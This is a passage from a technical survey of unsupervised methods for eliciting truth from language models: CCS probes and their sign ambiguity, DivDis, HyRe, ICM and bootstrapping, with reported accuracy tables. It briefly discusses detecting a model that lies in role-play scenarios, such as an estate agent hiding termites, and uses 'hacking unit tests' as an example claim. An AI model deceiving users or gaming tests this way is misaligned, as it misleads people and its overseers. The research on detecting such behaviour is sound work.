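The more serious difficulty is that the right candidate may not be on the list. Another test used images made of four smaller pictures, each of which predicted the source labels perfectly. With four heads, the best head for the handwritten digits scored 99.4 percent, but the best head for the hardest picture scored 53.4 percent, barely above chance. The upper bound for that picture was 68.7 percent, so the network could have learned much more about it than any of the heads did. If that picture had been the right feature, no number of labels could have selected a good head.

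*Agree to Disagree* (2022), which appeared at the same time as DivDis, takes a similar approach. It tries to spread a group of classifiers as widely as possible over the solutions that fit the training data, so that at least one is close to the unknown right one. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found that the best learning algorithm for these methods depends on the unlabeled data, and that using the second-best choice can reduce accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Adding more classifiers didn't solve the problem. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) continues this line of work.

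A more recent method, HyRe, weights the candidates instead of choosing one. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) applies it to reward models, which predict how well people will rate a chatbot's answers. Tastes differ, so different heads may be right for different users. HyRe starts with equal weights and multiplies a head's weight by $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, each time that head gets a labeled example wrong. With one to five examples from each user or domain, this improved accuracy by 20 percent across 32 personalization tasks.

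HyRe has the same limitation as DivDis, because no weighting of the heads can produce a preference outside their range. Reweighting with a few examples is an efficient way to use what the heads have already learned, but further training can teach the model something new. In a test on preferences for harmless answers, reweighting raised accuracy from 50.9 to 57.7 percent, while a model trained specifically for those preferences reached 73.3 percent.

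For some problems, it is possible to prove that a list of answers includes a good one. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, consider a dataset in which only a share $\alpha$ is genuine and the rest could be anything, including points chosen by an adversary. If $\alpha = 1/2$, the fake half could be an exact but shifted copy of the genuine half, and nobody could tell which was which. In *list-decodable learning*, a program could still output two answers, one for each half, with a guarantee that one of them is right. A problem is $(m, \epsilon)$ list-decodably solvable if an efficient algorithm can output at most $m$ answers, at least one of which has an error of at most $\epsilon$.

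Returning a list of candidate answers works because fake data that resemble the genuine data can't shift the answer much, and the algorithm can separate very different fake data into a cluster of their own. For estimating an average, Charikar and colleagues achieve an error of about $\sigma/\sqrt\alpha$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the data that is genuine and $\sigma$ describes how widely the genuine data are spread. In good cases, the list has about $1/\alpha$ entries. If a tenth of the data is genuine, the error is a little over three times the spread, and the list has about ten entries in good cases.

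They expect about $\log m$ trusted data points to then be enough to choose among $m$ answers, the same slow growth as in the table above. They call learning with such points the semi-verified model. The list is guaranteed to contain a good answer because they assume that a share $\alpha$ of the data is genuine. For a language model, the corresponding assumption is the third step of Burns's argument, that the model represents what is actually true. The method would also need to find the feature that represents it, and neither CCS nor DivDis comes with a proof that it will.

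## Truth probes in language models and their missing sign

CCS is not guaranteed to find the truth, so the case for it rests on experiments. In 2022, Burns and colleagues tested it on six language models and ten datasets of two-answer questions. The tasks included judging whether a review was positive, which ending suited a story, and whether one sentence followed from another. The models are old and small by current standards, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

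CCS was compared with two other methods. *Calibrated zero-shot* asks the model each question directly and takes the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability, after shifting the threshold so that both answers come up equally often. The other method, an ordinary probe trained on labels, served as a ceiling. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over all the datasets and about nine wordings of each question.

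| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

Burns and colleagues left the sixth model, T0, out of the averages because its training included nine of the ten datasets. CCS leads zero-shot by four points, but by just under two when T5 is also excluded.

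CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the question and to a prefix of absurd wrong answers in the prompt. The prefix reduced UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This suggests that CCS can find correct answers even when the prompt misleads the model, but Burns and colleagues found that a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so the model's accuracy may have dropped just because the prompt was unusual.

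### What the scoring gave away

All the CCS figures are partition accuracies, with the sign taken from the test labels. This slightly inflates the score of a probe that has learned nothing. Random guesses average about 52 percent on nine of the ten test sets, which have 400 questions each, and about 53 percent on the tenth, which has 200. A probe well above chance gains nothing, because the orientation that scores higher is nearly always the right one. The inflation can therefore explain at most about two of the four points.

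The free sign itself is worth more. Zero-shot doesn't need one, because the model's output is already the word "Yes" or "No". Suppose that CCS had a partition accuracy of exactly 71.2 percent on every dataset, and somebody had to orient it on each one by a vote among random labels. Its expected accuracy would be 59 percent with one label, 63 with three and 65 with five. It would take about nine labels per dataset to overtake zero-shot. (The real accuracies vary a lot between datasets, so this is only a rough figure.)

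Burns and colleagues also trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on the others. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 percent, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. This is good evidence that one direction in the activations separates right answers from wrong ones across very different tasks. But the scoring rule sets the orientation separately for each test set, so the result doesn't show that a single *sign* would have worked for all of them.

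### Using a few labeled items

The most direct remedy is to look up some answers. The number needed depends heavily on the dataset, as later results from Schouten and Bloem show. They ran CCS on the language model Llama-2-7B from 30 random starting points per dataset. The last column below gives how many randomly chosen labels a majority vote would need to get the sign right about 95 percent of the time, if the partition had the average accuracy.

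| Dataset | Average accuracy | Spread over 30 starts (standard deviation) | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 99% | under 1 point | 1 |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | under 1 point | 3 |
| Film reviews | 87% | under 1 point | 3 |
| SNLI (relations between sentences) | 71% | 14 points | about 13 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 59% | 6 points | about 80 |
| RTE (whether one sentence implies another) | 54% | 6 points | about 420 |

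Random starts should produce reversed probes about half the time, so Schouten and Bloem must have corrected the signs before averaging. Otherwise the runs on cities would have split between 99 percent and 1 percent accuracy.

On the easy datasets, very few labels are enough to determine the sign. On RTE, the labels needed to orient the probe would be more useful for training a new one, and the 54 percent accuracy may be little more than chance with a favorable choice of sign. Schouten and Bloem find that CCS is unreliable on datasets whose contrast pairs fail to isolate a single feature. On SNLI, for example, training from different starting points may have produced probes for different features, in which case labels would be needed to choose a good probe as well as its sign.

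### The conjunction argument

Burns and colleagues also describe, in an appendix, a way to find the sign without any labels. It uses conjunctions, which are statements joined by "and". Take these four statements:

- A: Paris is in France.
- B: Whales are mammals.
- C: Seven is an even number.
- D: Spiders are birds.

Suppose a probe puts statements A and B in one pile and C and D in the other, and an observer who doesn't know whether any of them is true wants to know which pile is the true one. The observer uses "and" to join each statement in one pile to each statement in the other, which gives "A and C", "A and D", "B and C" and "B and D". Whichever pile is true, each of these has exactly one true part, so all four are false. If the probe puts them with C and D, that is the false pile. As a check, the observer can replace "and" with "or". All four statements are then true, and the probe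 should put them with A and B.

The statements A and B have to come from different piles. If they come from the same pile, "A and B" has the same truth value as each of them, so it belongs in that pile under either orientation and can't be used to determine which pile is the true one.

Swapping "true" and "false" leaves the rule behind the CCS loss unchanged, but it turns the rule for "and" into the rule for "or". An observer who knows which word means "and" and which means "or" can therefore tell the orientations apart. This knowledge is outside information, but it isn't a label on any item.

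Mistakes in the partition do little harm. If each pile has accuracy $a$ and the mistakes are independent, a conjunction of statements from different piles is true with probability $a(1-a)$. That is 9 percent at $a = 0.9$, about 20 percent at $a = 0.712$, and 25 percent for a partition no better than chance. Most of the conjunctions are false even at chance, because two random statements from a balanced collection are both true only a quarter of the time.

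The argument depends much more on how the model represents conjunctions. The model has to compute whether "A and C" is true, and its activations have to encode the result along the same direction, with the same sign, as for simple statements. A conjunction is also longer than its parts, so the probe might classify it by length or some other irrelevant difference.

Contrast pairs help with this last problem. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) points out that a trained CCS probe answers "Yes" exactly when

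$$\theta^{\mathsf T}\left(\phi^+ - \phi^-\right) > 0,$$

where $\theta$ contains the probe's weights and $\phi^+$ and $\phi^-$ are the activations for the two halves of the pair, after the averages have come off. Anything that the halves share, such as their length, cancels in the subtraction. The observer therefore has to turn each conjunction into a contrast pair of its own, ending once in "Yes" and once in "No".

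If every conjunction in the set is false, then every "Yes" half is a false answer, and subtracting the average "Yes" activation removes the part that represents falsehood along with the part that represents the word. The remaining activations could fall on either side of the probe's decision boundary. Burns and colleagues normalized each dataset separately when they moved probes between datasets, so reusing their procedure on a set of false conjunctions would cause this problem. Mixing in an equal number of "or" statements avoids it.

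Burns and colleagues say only that the argument works "in principle". In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) provide some indirect support for it. They fitted a direction to the activations of simple statements and their negations, and it also separated true conjunctions and disjunctions from false ones. So the assumption seems plausible for two short facts joined together. Even then, the conjunction test supplies only a sign. It would not distinguish a probe that had found the truth from one that had found the human-belief labeling, because what people believe mostly obeys the rule for "and" too.

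### The meaning of the label words

The wording of the classes is a third source of the sign, since a language model's activations presumably reflect the meaning of a word like "positive". Scoville, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way*, use this to orient a method similar to CCS. They regard CCS itself as semi-supervised because it needs labels to fix the sign before it can make predictions.

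Their method first replaces uninformative labels with descriptive ones. For a question about whether a contract allows audits, "Yes" becomes "Right to audit" and "No" becomes "No right to audit". They run each phrase through the language model by itself, record the activations, and briefly train the probe to output 1 for one phrase and 0 for the other. Unsupervised training follows. As with CCS, the probe's weights at the start of that training determine which of the two orientations it reaches, and the pretraining is meant to start it on the correct side.

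When the prompt already contains solved examples, Scoville and colleagues instead pretrain on the task's prompt with the example left blank, followed by each label, and on the solved examples. The probe therefore does get a few real labels.

The table compares F1 scores for the two ways of finding the sign. The number before each arrow is the score when the test labels determine the sign, as in the CCS experiments, and the number after it is the score with pretraining. F1 combines the share of items assigned to a class that belong to it with the share of the class's items that the method finds.

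| Language model | Reviews | Contracts | Legal posts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.7 → 95.5 | 93.1 → 93.4 | 88.1 → 87.8 | 92.3 → 92.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 95.4 → 95.2 | 91.3 → 81.7 | 80.5 → 78.7 | 89.1 → 85.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.5 → 95.5 | 79.8 → 75.9 | 78.3 → 51.2 | 84.5 → 74.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 95.4 → 95.4 | 88.9 → 63.4 | 69.7 → 77.9 | 84.7 → 78.9 |
| DeBERTa | 95.3 → 95.2 | 72.0 → 60.4 | 49.9 → 46.3 | 72.4 → 67.3 |

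On reviews, the label words chose the sign almost perfectly without any labeled reviews. The results in the other two columns are weaker, even though the prompts there included six labeled examples per task. For Llama-3-8B, the score on legal posts fell from 78.3 to 51.2, roughly what we would expect if the sign of each task had been chosen at random.

Pretraining must do more than set the sign, because in one case the score rose from 69.7 to 77.9 even though the better sign had already been chosen using the test labels. Pretraining probably led the probe to a different partition.

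Scoville and colleagues acknowledge that the pretraining sometimes leaves a probe with the wrong orientation. They also don't know why the Mistral models did better than Llama models of about the same size. This makes the method hard to rely on, since someone with a new model and task couldn't tell from these results whether to expect a loss of 0.1 points or 27.

Comparing the probe's labels with the model's own answers can orient the probe without ground-truth labels. In the CCS experiments, zero-shot answers were right 67.2 percent of the time on average. If their errors were independent of the probe's, a correctly oriented probe with accuracy 71.2 percent would agree with them on about 57 percent of questions, and a reversed one on about 43 percent. A few hundred unlabeled questions are enough to distinguish these cases. But this method relies on the model's outputs, which the probe is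 supposed to check. If a model gave false answers to most of the questions, the comparison would pick the reversed orientation, and the probe would label most of those false answers as true.

### Known class proportions

Someone who knows that most of the answers are "Yes" can label the larger pile "Yes". This doesn't work in the CCS experiments, where both answers are equally common, but with unequal classes it works even for a mediocre partition. If 70 percent of the answers are "Yes" and the partition is right 71.2 percent of the time in each class, the "Yes" pile should hold about 58 percent of the questions. With 1,000 questions, it would almost never be the smaller pile by chance.

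Lopsided mistakes are more dangerous. Suppose 550 of 1,000 statements are true, and a partition puts 100 of the true ones in the wrong pile but sorts all the false ones correctly. The partition is 90 percent accurate, yet the pile of true statements has only 450 members. Someone who assumes the larger pile is the true one will label the piles backwards and get 10 percent accuracy, and more unlabeled data will only reinforce the mistake. A majority vote of three random labels would have given the right answer 97 percent of the time.

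### When negation reverses the sign

All four remedies look for one sign. Truth probes can need more than one, and the best-studied reason is negation. Bürger and colleagues credit Levinstein and Herrmann with showing that an earlier probe, trained only on affirmative statements such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", failed on statements containing "not". To explain the failure, Bürger and colleagues approximate the activation vector of a statement as

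$$\hat{\mathbf a} = \boldsymbol\mu + \tau\,\mathbf t_G + \tau p\,\mathbf t_P.$$

Here $\boldsymbol\mu$ is the average activation for statements of the same kind and topic, $\tau$ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction $\mathbf t_G$ points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. Along the polarity-sensitive direction $\mathbf t_P$, true statements lie ahead of false ones when both are affirmative, but behind them when both are negated.

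Going from false to true changes the activations by $2(\mathbf t_G + \mathbf t_P)$ for affirmative statements and by $2(\mathbf t_G - \mathbf t_P)$ for negated ones. A probe that responds more to $\mathbf t_P$ than to $\mathbf t_G$ therefore has opposite signs for the two kinds of statement. Bürger and colleagues found both directions in several families of language models, and Schouten and Bloem later replicated the result with their own method.

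*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, studies fourteen small language models, none with much more than three billion parameters. Its negation results come from a single model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The method uses pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". It subtracts one sentence's activations from the other's and finds the direction along which these differences are largest.

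The preprint includes a short proof that this direction doesn't depend on knowing which sentence is true. Let $h_i^A$ and $h_i^B$ be the activations for the two sentences of pair $i$, and let $s_i$ be +1 or −1 depending on which of them somebody has marked as true. The difference is $d_i = s_i(h_i^A - h_i^B)$, and the directions depend only on the matrix

$$\sum_i d_i d_i^{\mathsf T} = \sum_i s_i^2\,(h_i^A - h_i^B)(h_i^A - h_i^B)^{\mathsf T}.$$

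Since $s_i^2 = 1$, the marks drop out, so scrambling them all would leave the axis unchanged. We still need one bit for the whole collection to specify which end of the axis means "true".

Vicidomini is unusually careful about calling this label-free, and separates three levels of supervision:

1. Building the pairs requires labels, because the author of a pair has to know that the Sun is a star and not a planet.
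2. Fitting the axis requires only the knowledge that the two sentences in each pair differ in truth.
3. Choosing the sign and measuring the result require labels again.

The results use the AUC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. It is 0.5 for a useless axis and 1 for a perfect one. An axis fitted to affirmative statements reached 0.981 on affirmative statements about other facts and 0.079 on negated ones. Reversing the scores turns 0.079 into 0.921, so the axis still separated true from false negated statements very well, but it needed the opposite sign. The general direction, which Vicidomini fitted with labels for both kinds of statement, scored 0.954 on negated statements.

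The problem gets worse when the unlabeled data mix affirmative and negated statements. Vicidomini fitted an axis to mixed pairs without marking which were negated, and it aligned almost exactly with the polarity-sensitive direction (a cosine of 0.959, where 1 is perfect alignment) and hardly at all with the general one (0.157). On a collection that is half affirmative and half negated, such an axis would be right about one half and wrong about the other, whichever sign it got. It would need two anchors, one affirmative and one negated. Sorting the statements into these two groups requires no labels, because the negated ones contain the word "not".

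Pairing each statement with its own negation should avoid the problem. In Bürger and colleagues' equation, a true affirmative statement contributes $\mathbf t_G + \mathbf t_P$, and its false negation contributes $-\mathbf t_G + \mathbf t_P$. Subtracting the second from the first cancels $\mathbf t_P$ and leaves $2\mathbf t_G$. If the affirmative statement is false, the difference is $-2\mathbf t_G$. After the usual subtraction of averages, only the general direction is left, so one sign should work for both kinds of statement. When Bürger and colleagues trained CCS on such pairs, it averaged 84.8 percent accuracy on topics it hadn't seen, compared with 94.6 percent for a probe trained on labels.

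They also tested whether a sign learned from simple facts carries over to harder cases, using role-playing scenarios in which a language model had a reason to lie, for instance as an estate agent selling a house with termites. A probe they had trained with labels on simple statements distinguished 49 clear lies from 55 clear truthful answers with 93.8 percent accuracy. CCS reached 73 percent, and its accuracy varied a lot from run to run. The sign from simple facts was still right for these lies, at least for the supervised probe. That is encouraging for orienting a probe on questions people can answer, although a person could recognize these lies.

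### Where else labels enter

Setting the sign is the most visible use of labels in an "unsupervised" probe, but other uses may draw more information from them. The sign requires at most one bit, while choosing the best of nine prompts by accuracy can use up to 3.2 bits, and choosing the best of 29 layers can use up to 4.9.

Vicidomini measured how much searching for the best layer can inflate a probe's AUC. For 45 pairs of well-known facts, he repeatedly swapped "true" and "false" at random within the pairs, which made the labels meaningless, and reran everything, including the layer search. The best layer still had an average AUC of 0.588, and one run in twenty exceeded 0.664. The real labels gave 0.938, which is clearly better than chance, but an AUC of 0.6 from such a search would be no evidence that the probe had found anything.

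The following table lists the main steps at which labels can enter, with an example of each and a way to do without them.

| Step | Example | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Building pairs | Vicidomini wrote a true and a false version of each fact | Negate each statement, or add "Yes" and "No" to each question |
| Balancing the answers | Burns and colleagues sampled both answers equally often | Keep the natural proportions |
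| Choosing a layer | Bürger and colleagues took the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart | Fix the layer in advance, or compare unsupervised losses |
| Choosing a prompt | Burns and colleagues used the prompt with the best zero-shot accuracy when they trained on very few pairs | Average over all prompts |
| Choosing training settings | Scoville and colleagues used between 32 and 1,024 rounds of pretraining, depending on the model | Fix the settings in advance, or compare unsupervised losses |
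| Training the language model | UnifiedQA had learned from labeled questions | Use a model trained only on raw text |
| Measuring accuracy | Every experiment above | Not possible |

Burns and colleagues already did several of these things without labels. They ran CCS ten times on each dataset and kept the run with the lowest unsupervised loss. They used the same loss to decide which part of a model to read the activations from, and they chose a learning rate that reliably kept it low. For most results, they averaged over all prompts. They also tested a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words. It scored 93.7 percent on Amazon reviews, about the same as the version also trained on labeled sentence pairs.

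Their topic questions did depend on labels, because each question offered a news article's correct topic and a random wrong one, and writing it required knowing the correct topic. They could have asked "Is this article about sport?" instead. With four equally common topics, the answer would be "No" three times in four, so the proportions would also have supplied the sign.

Choosing a layer by unsupervised loss can fail because the layer with the lowest loss may be the one where some feature unrelated to truth stands out most. Choosing by accuracy protects against this. Laurito and colleagues, who were trying to remove such features, took activations from three quarters of the way through the model because earlier trials had shown that probes were more accurate in that region. Choosing one layer for many datasets this way requires little supervision, since a few labeled datasets are enough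 if later datasets behave the same way.

Measuring accuracy is the only step that requires ground-truth labels. Without them, a team could build its pairs by negation, fix the layer in advance, average over prompts and take the sign from the label words, but it wouldn't know whether the sign was right. Looking up a few answers would show that, but the same answers would have been enough to set the sign in the first place.

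## A few labeled examples in prompts and fine-tuning

A truth probe can come out reversed because its output is only a number. A language model that answers "True" or "False" already has some information about which label is which, because it has learned from ordinary text how people use those words. Several recent methods therefore have the model label a collection of items in words, then use these labels as examples for the same model.

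A *base model* has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. If it is simply asked whether a claim is true (*zero-shot prompting*), it may do no better than guessing, even when it has the relevant knowledge. It usually does better when the prompt begins with some labeled examples (*few-shot prompting*) or when labeled examples are used to adjust its weights (*fine-tuning*). Researchers normally take these examples from a benchmark, whose correct answers are called *golden labels*. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) instead had the model produce the labels itself, using a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM).

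### How ICM searches for labels

Each item is a claim followed by the words "I think this Claim is", and its label is "True" or "False". ICM looks for a set $D$ of labeled items with a high score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_{i} \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i}) - I(D),$$

where $x_i$ is an item, $y_i$ is its label, and $D_{-i}$ contains all the other labeled items.

The sum measures *mutual predictability*. For each item, ICM hides the label, puts all the other labeled items in the prompt, and records the log probability the model gives to the hidden label. The sum is high if the labels follow one concept that the model can pick up from the examples. Labeling everything "True" would also make the labels predictable, so $I(D)$ counts contradictions between pairs of labels. For instance, two different answers to the same math question can't both be true, and neither can "A is better than B" and "B is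 better than A". The number $\alpha$ sets the weight of predictability relative to consistency.

Finding the best labels exactly would take far too long for a realistic collection, so ICM uses an approximate search:

1. Pick K items at random and label them at random. Wen and colleagues found that K = 8 often works well. With no starting examples, accuracy is close to chance, and starting with random labels on every item often traps the search among bad labelings.
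2. Repair any contradictions among the starting labels. For each contradictory pair, try every consistent combination of the two labels and keep the one with the highest score.
3. Pick another item and give it the label that the model finds more probable in light of the rest. The search can pick an item that already has a label, which lets it correct earlier mistakes.
4. Repair any contradictions that the new label causes.
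5. Keep the change if the score has gone up. If the score has changed by a negative amount $\Delta$, keep the change with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ falls as the search goes on.

The repair comes before the decision on whether to keep a new label, so a correct label can overturn several wrong old ones instead of being rejected for contradicting them.

The last step comes from *simulated annealing*, a search technique that accepts some bad moves early on to avoid getting stuck. Suppose the model gives a new label a probability of 0.9. With $\alpha = 50$, the usual setting, this label lowers the score by 5.3 unless it makes the other labels easier to predict. ICM would keep the label 59 percent of the time at the first step, 5 percent at the hundredth and 2 percent at the thousandth.

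Wen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 base models, with 8 billion parameters for the math task and 70 billion for the others. The table shows accuracy in percent. For CCS, they used the test labels to choose the sign and the best layer.

| Task | Zero-shot | CCS | ICM | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (is this solution to a math problem correct?) | 48 | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 (golden) |
| TruthfulQA (is this answer true or a misconception?) | 60 | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 (golden) |
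| Alpaca (which chatbot answer is better?) | 50 | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (human) |
| Blog posts (which author is a man?) | about 65 | not tested | 79.7 | 80.5 (golden) |

On the blog posts, human annotators got only about 60 percent right, so ICM clearly did better than the people who might have supervised it. On Alpaca, the correct answer was the majority view of four people, while each training label came from one person. ICM therefore predicted a group's opinion better than training on individual opinions did, which doesn't show that it surpassed human judgement.

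### What sets the sign when the starting labels are random

Random starting labels contain no information about the orientation. If the search kept whichever orientation they happened to favor, about half of all runs would end up reversed, but the reported variation between runs is less than one percentage point. When Wen and colleagues started the search on TruthfulQA with all wrong labels, using the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy dropped only moderately. Starting with all correct labels gave about the same average accuracy as starting with random ones, with slightly less variation.

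The sign must come from somewhere else, and the main source is probably the wording of the task. Wen and colleagues give an example with four claims:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Consistency requires opposite labels within each pair. Labeling the second and fourth claims "True" satisfies this, but so does labeling the first and third "True". The model assigns the former a higher probability because it has learned what "harmless" and "True" mean. If two arbitrary symbols replaced "True" and "False", this advantage would presumably disappear. A majority vote of about seven random golden labels would then pick the correct orientation about 95 percent of the time, if the correctly oriented labeling is 77 percent accurate.

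For math problems, the consistency rule also helps determine the sign. Suppose a question has one correct answer and two different wrong ones. The right labeling has one "True" and two "False". Its reverse labels two contradictory answers "True", so it scores worse. Like the conjunction test for probes, this works because the rule treats "true" and "false" differently. The rule for Alpaca doesn't help determine the sign, because reversing every label still leaves exactly one of "A is better" and "B is better" marked as true.

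The wording also selects the concept, which takes more information than choosing a sign. Asking which answer is "more helpful and harmless" rules out most other ways of sorting the answers. Anthropic's *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a post announcing ICM, acknowledges that the method still needs human input such as a task description. A commenter on the post who had been replicating the work also gave much of the credit to such "semantic anchors".

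ICM fails when the description doesn't identify the concept. Wen and colleagues invented a person who likes poems about the sun, and built pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing connects the model's idea of a good poem to the sun. A few golden labels could identify this preference as well as orient the labeling. If it were one of 1,024 possible preferences, and each of the others disagreed with it on half the pairs, labels on 15 random pairs would usually be enough, though a single sentence mentioning the sun would take even less effort.

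Moral judgements are a less artificial test of which concepts ICM can find. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested ICM with four language models. On Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgements by crowd workers, ICM was at least 81 percent accurate with every model. On a second benchmark, it raised the accuracy of the smaller Llama model from 65 to 86 percent for commonsense morality, but only from 52 to 60 percent for questions about which of two outcomes is more pleasant. Norm Bank records what people think is right without claiming that they are correct, so a high score there means that ICM found the human-belief labeling. That was the aim here, but it would be a failure if the goal were to find facts that people get wrong.

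### Random labels, predicted labels and golden labels

ICM combines several ideas, some of which may contribute little. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested the ideas separately on the same four tasks. Its simplest method puts examples with random labels in the prompt, half "True" and half "False". Min, Lyu and colleagues had already studied such prompts in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022). Even with random labels, the examples give the model the format of the task and the words to answer with.

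A more elaborate method, *bootstrapping*, collects the model's zero-shot answers and puts some of them in a new prompt as if they were correct labels. It then does the same with the answers to that prompt. *Consistent bootstrapping* also removes contradictions after each round.

Shrivastava and colleagues measured how much of the gap between zero-shot prompting and golden labels each method closed. If zero-shot accuracy is 50 percent and golden labels raise it to 70, a method that reaches 65 closes 75 percent of the gap. Two random labels closed between 53 and 93 percent of it, depending on the task. Consistent bootstrapping closed between 83 and 100 percent, and between 91 and 99 percent when they fine-tuned the model.

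| Task | Random labels | Golden labels | Bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | One label comes within a point of golden few-shot prompts | Almost no better than random | Adds little |
| GSM8K | Four labels add about 10 points, up to a limit of about 61% | About 68% with 16 labels | Needs two rounds to help much |
| TruthfulQA | Four labels add about 13 points | Better than random | Gets closer to golden with each round |
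| Blog posts | Clearly worse than zero-shot (about 75%) | About 78% with many labels | One round matches golden few-shot prompts |

On Alpaca, the model evidently orients its answers by what the words mean, not by the label in the prompt. Otherwise a single random label would reverse its answers half the time, and accuracy would average 50 percent. Relying on meaning protects the model from wrong labels, but it also makes a correct label a weak anchor, because the model may ignore that too. Labels do have some effect on GSM8K, where accuracy with 16 golden labels is about seven points higher than the best accuracy with random ones.

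These results also make it doubtful that ICM works because of mutual predictability. In a comment on Anthropic's post, someone who was mentoring follow-up experiments says the experiments made them more skeptical of this explanation. However, bootstrapping may improve mutual predictability indirectly, because each new label depends on earlier ones. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, ICM's labels worked better as examples than golden labels with the same number of random errors. ICM's mistakes therefore seem to fit a concept the model already has, so they are probably systematic.

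ICM was difficult to reproduce. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the official code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 percent and then fell to about 46 percent before the program had finished 256 items. On the blog posts, accuracy peaked at about 65 percent and fell to 60 percent. Someone with golden labels could have stopped the search when accuracy peaked, but that would have made the method supervised.

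The TruthfulQA result has a more basic problem because ICM's consistency rule for this task uses the golden labels. The rule requires two answers to the same question to get the same label exactly when their golden labels match. In effect, the program receives a perfect partition of the answers to each question and only has to decide which group is true. For a question with six answers, the golden labels supply five of the six bits. If one answer is obviously false, the rule labels the other five correctly even if the model knows nothing about them. Shrivastava and colleagues kept this rule to make their results comparable with ICM's, so their TruthfulQA figures have the same problem.

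### A professor's opinion and other salient features

The four tasks are also unusually easy for unsupervised methods, because the classes are roughly balanced and no feature stands out more than the one the experimenters want. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They assume researchers have a base model, a hard dataset without labels, and an easier one with labels. The easier dataset consists of statements about which of two numbers is larger.

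Most of their experiments used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They tested zero-shot prompts, prompts with random labels, and bootstrapping. They also tested several kinds of probe:

- CCS.
- PCA, which takes the direction along which the differences between the two halves of each contrast pair vary most.
- A probe trained only on the labeled number comparisons.
- A combined probe, trained to have a low CCS loss on the hard collection and to fit the labels on the easy one.
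- Ensembles, which add up the scores of 128 or 256 probes.

The purely unsupervised probes got their sign from the correct answers, as in earlier CCS experiments, so their failures below are not orientation errors.

The first test used math problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The model had to judge the claim that the first solution was more correct than the second. In one version, the prompt added that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random, and most methods lost over ten percentage points of accuracy. When Canavan and colleagues instead changed the punctuation of one solution, most methods stayed within five points of their original accuracy, and when they changed the tense, most lost no more than two. They suspect that agreement with the professor is the most prominent of the three features. Laurito and colleagues' clustering remedy, which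 had worked against random words, didn't appreciably help against the professor.

Two other tests used naturally occurring features. LIAR is a collection of political statements with separate, uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Every method gave answers that matched leaning better than correctness when the prompt asked about leaning, and all except ensembles of PCA probes did so even when it asked about correctness. On Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, the prompt asked whether each comment was sexually explicit, but only bootstrapping gave answers that clearly matched this better than toxicity. The wording of the task seems to orient ICM well, but in these tests it was not enough to select the right feature when another one stood out more.

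Ensembles are meant to include the right feature when we don't know which one it is. Each of the 256 probes has its own sign, so adding them directly could make them cancel out. In one version, the program adds the probes one at a time, first reversing any probe that disagrees with the running total on more than half the items. This reduces 256 unknown signs to one, but the majority of the probes may still follow the wrong feature.

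Another version weights each probe by how well it does on the number comparisons. A probe with an AUC of 0.9 there gets about 55 times the weight of a probe at chance. The easy labels therefore determine which probes count most, as well as the sign. Ensembles and combined probes sometimes did better than the other methods, but neither was reliable.

Easy labels helped in one test with imbalanced data. The task was to detect malicious sequences of computer commands, and at least 99 percent of the sequences in the training collection were safe. The probe trained on number comparisons, which did not use this collection, reached an AUC of 0.87 on the larger model, while no other method exceeded 0.75. On the smaller model, the same probe reached only 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 when its training data were balanced.

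Canavan and colleagues also mixed math solutions with political claims that have no objectively correct answer. Ideally, a method would score the math confidently and give the political claims middling scores. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method was about as confident on the political claims as on the math, even though some ranked the math solutions well. Labels on number comparisons couldn't have corrected this, because every number comparison has a correct answer.

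### What labels on an easier dataset can exclude

Labels on easy items can rule out a rival feature only if labeling by that feature would get some of those items wrong. The table applies this to the professor experiment and some simpler cases.

| What the probe follows | On the number comparisons | Do the easy labels exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
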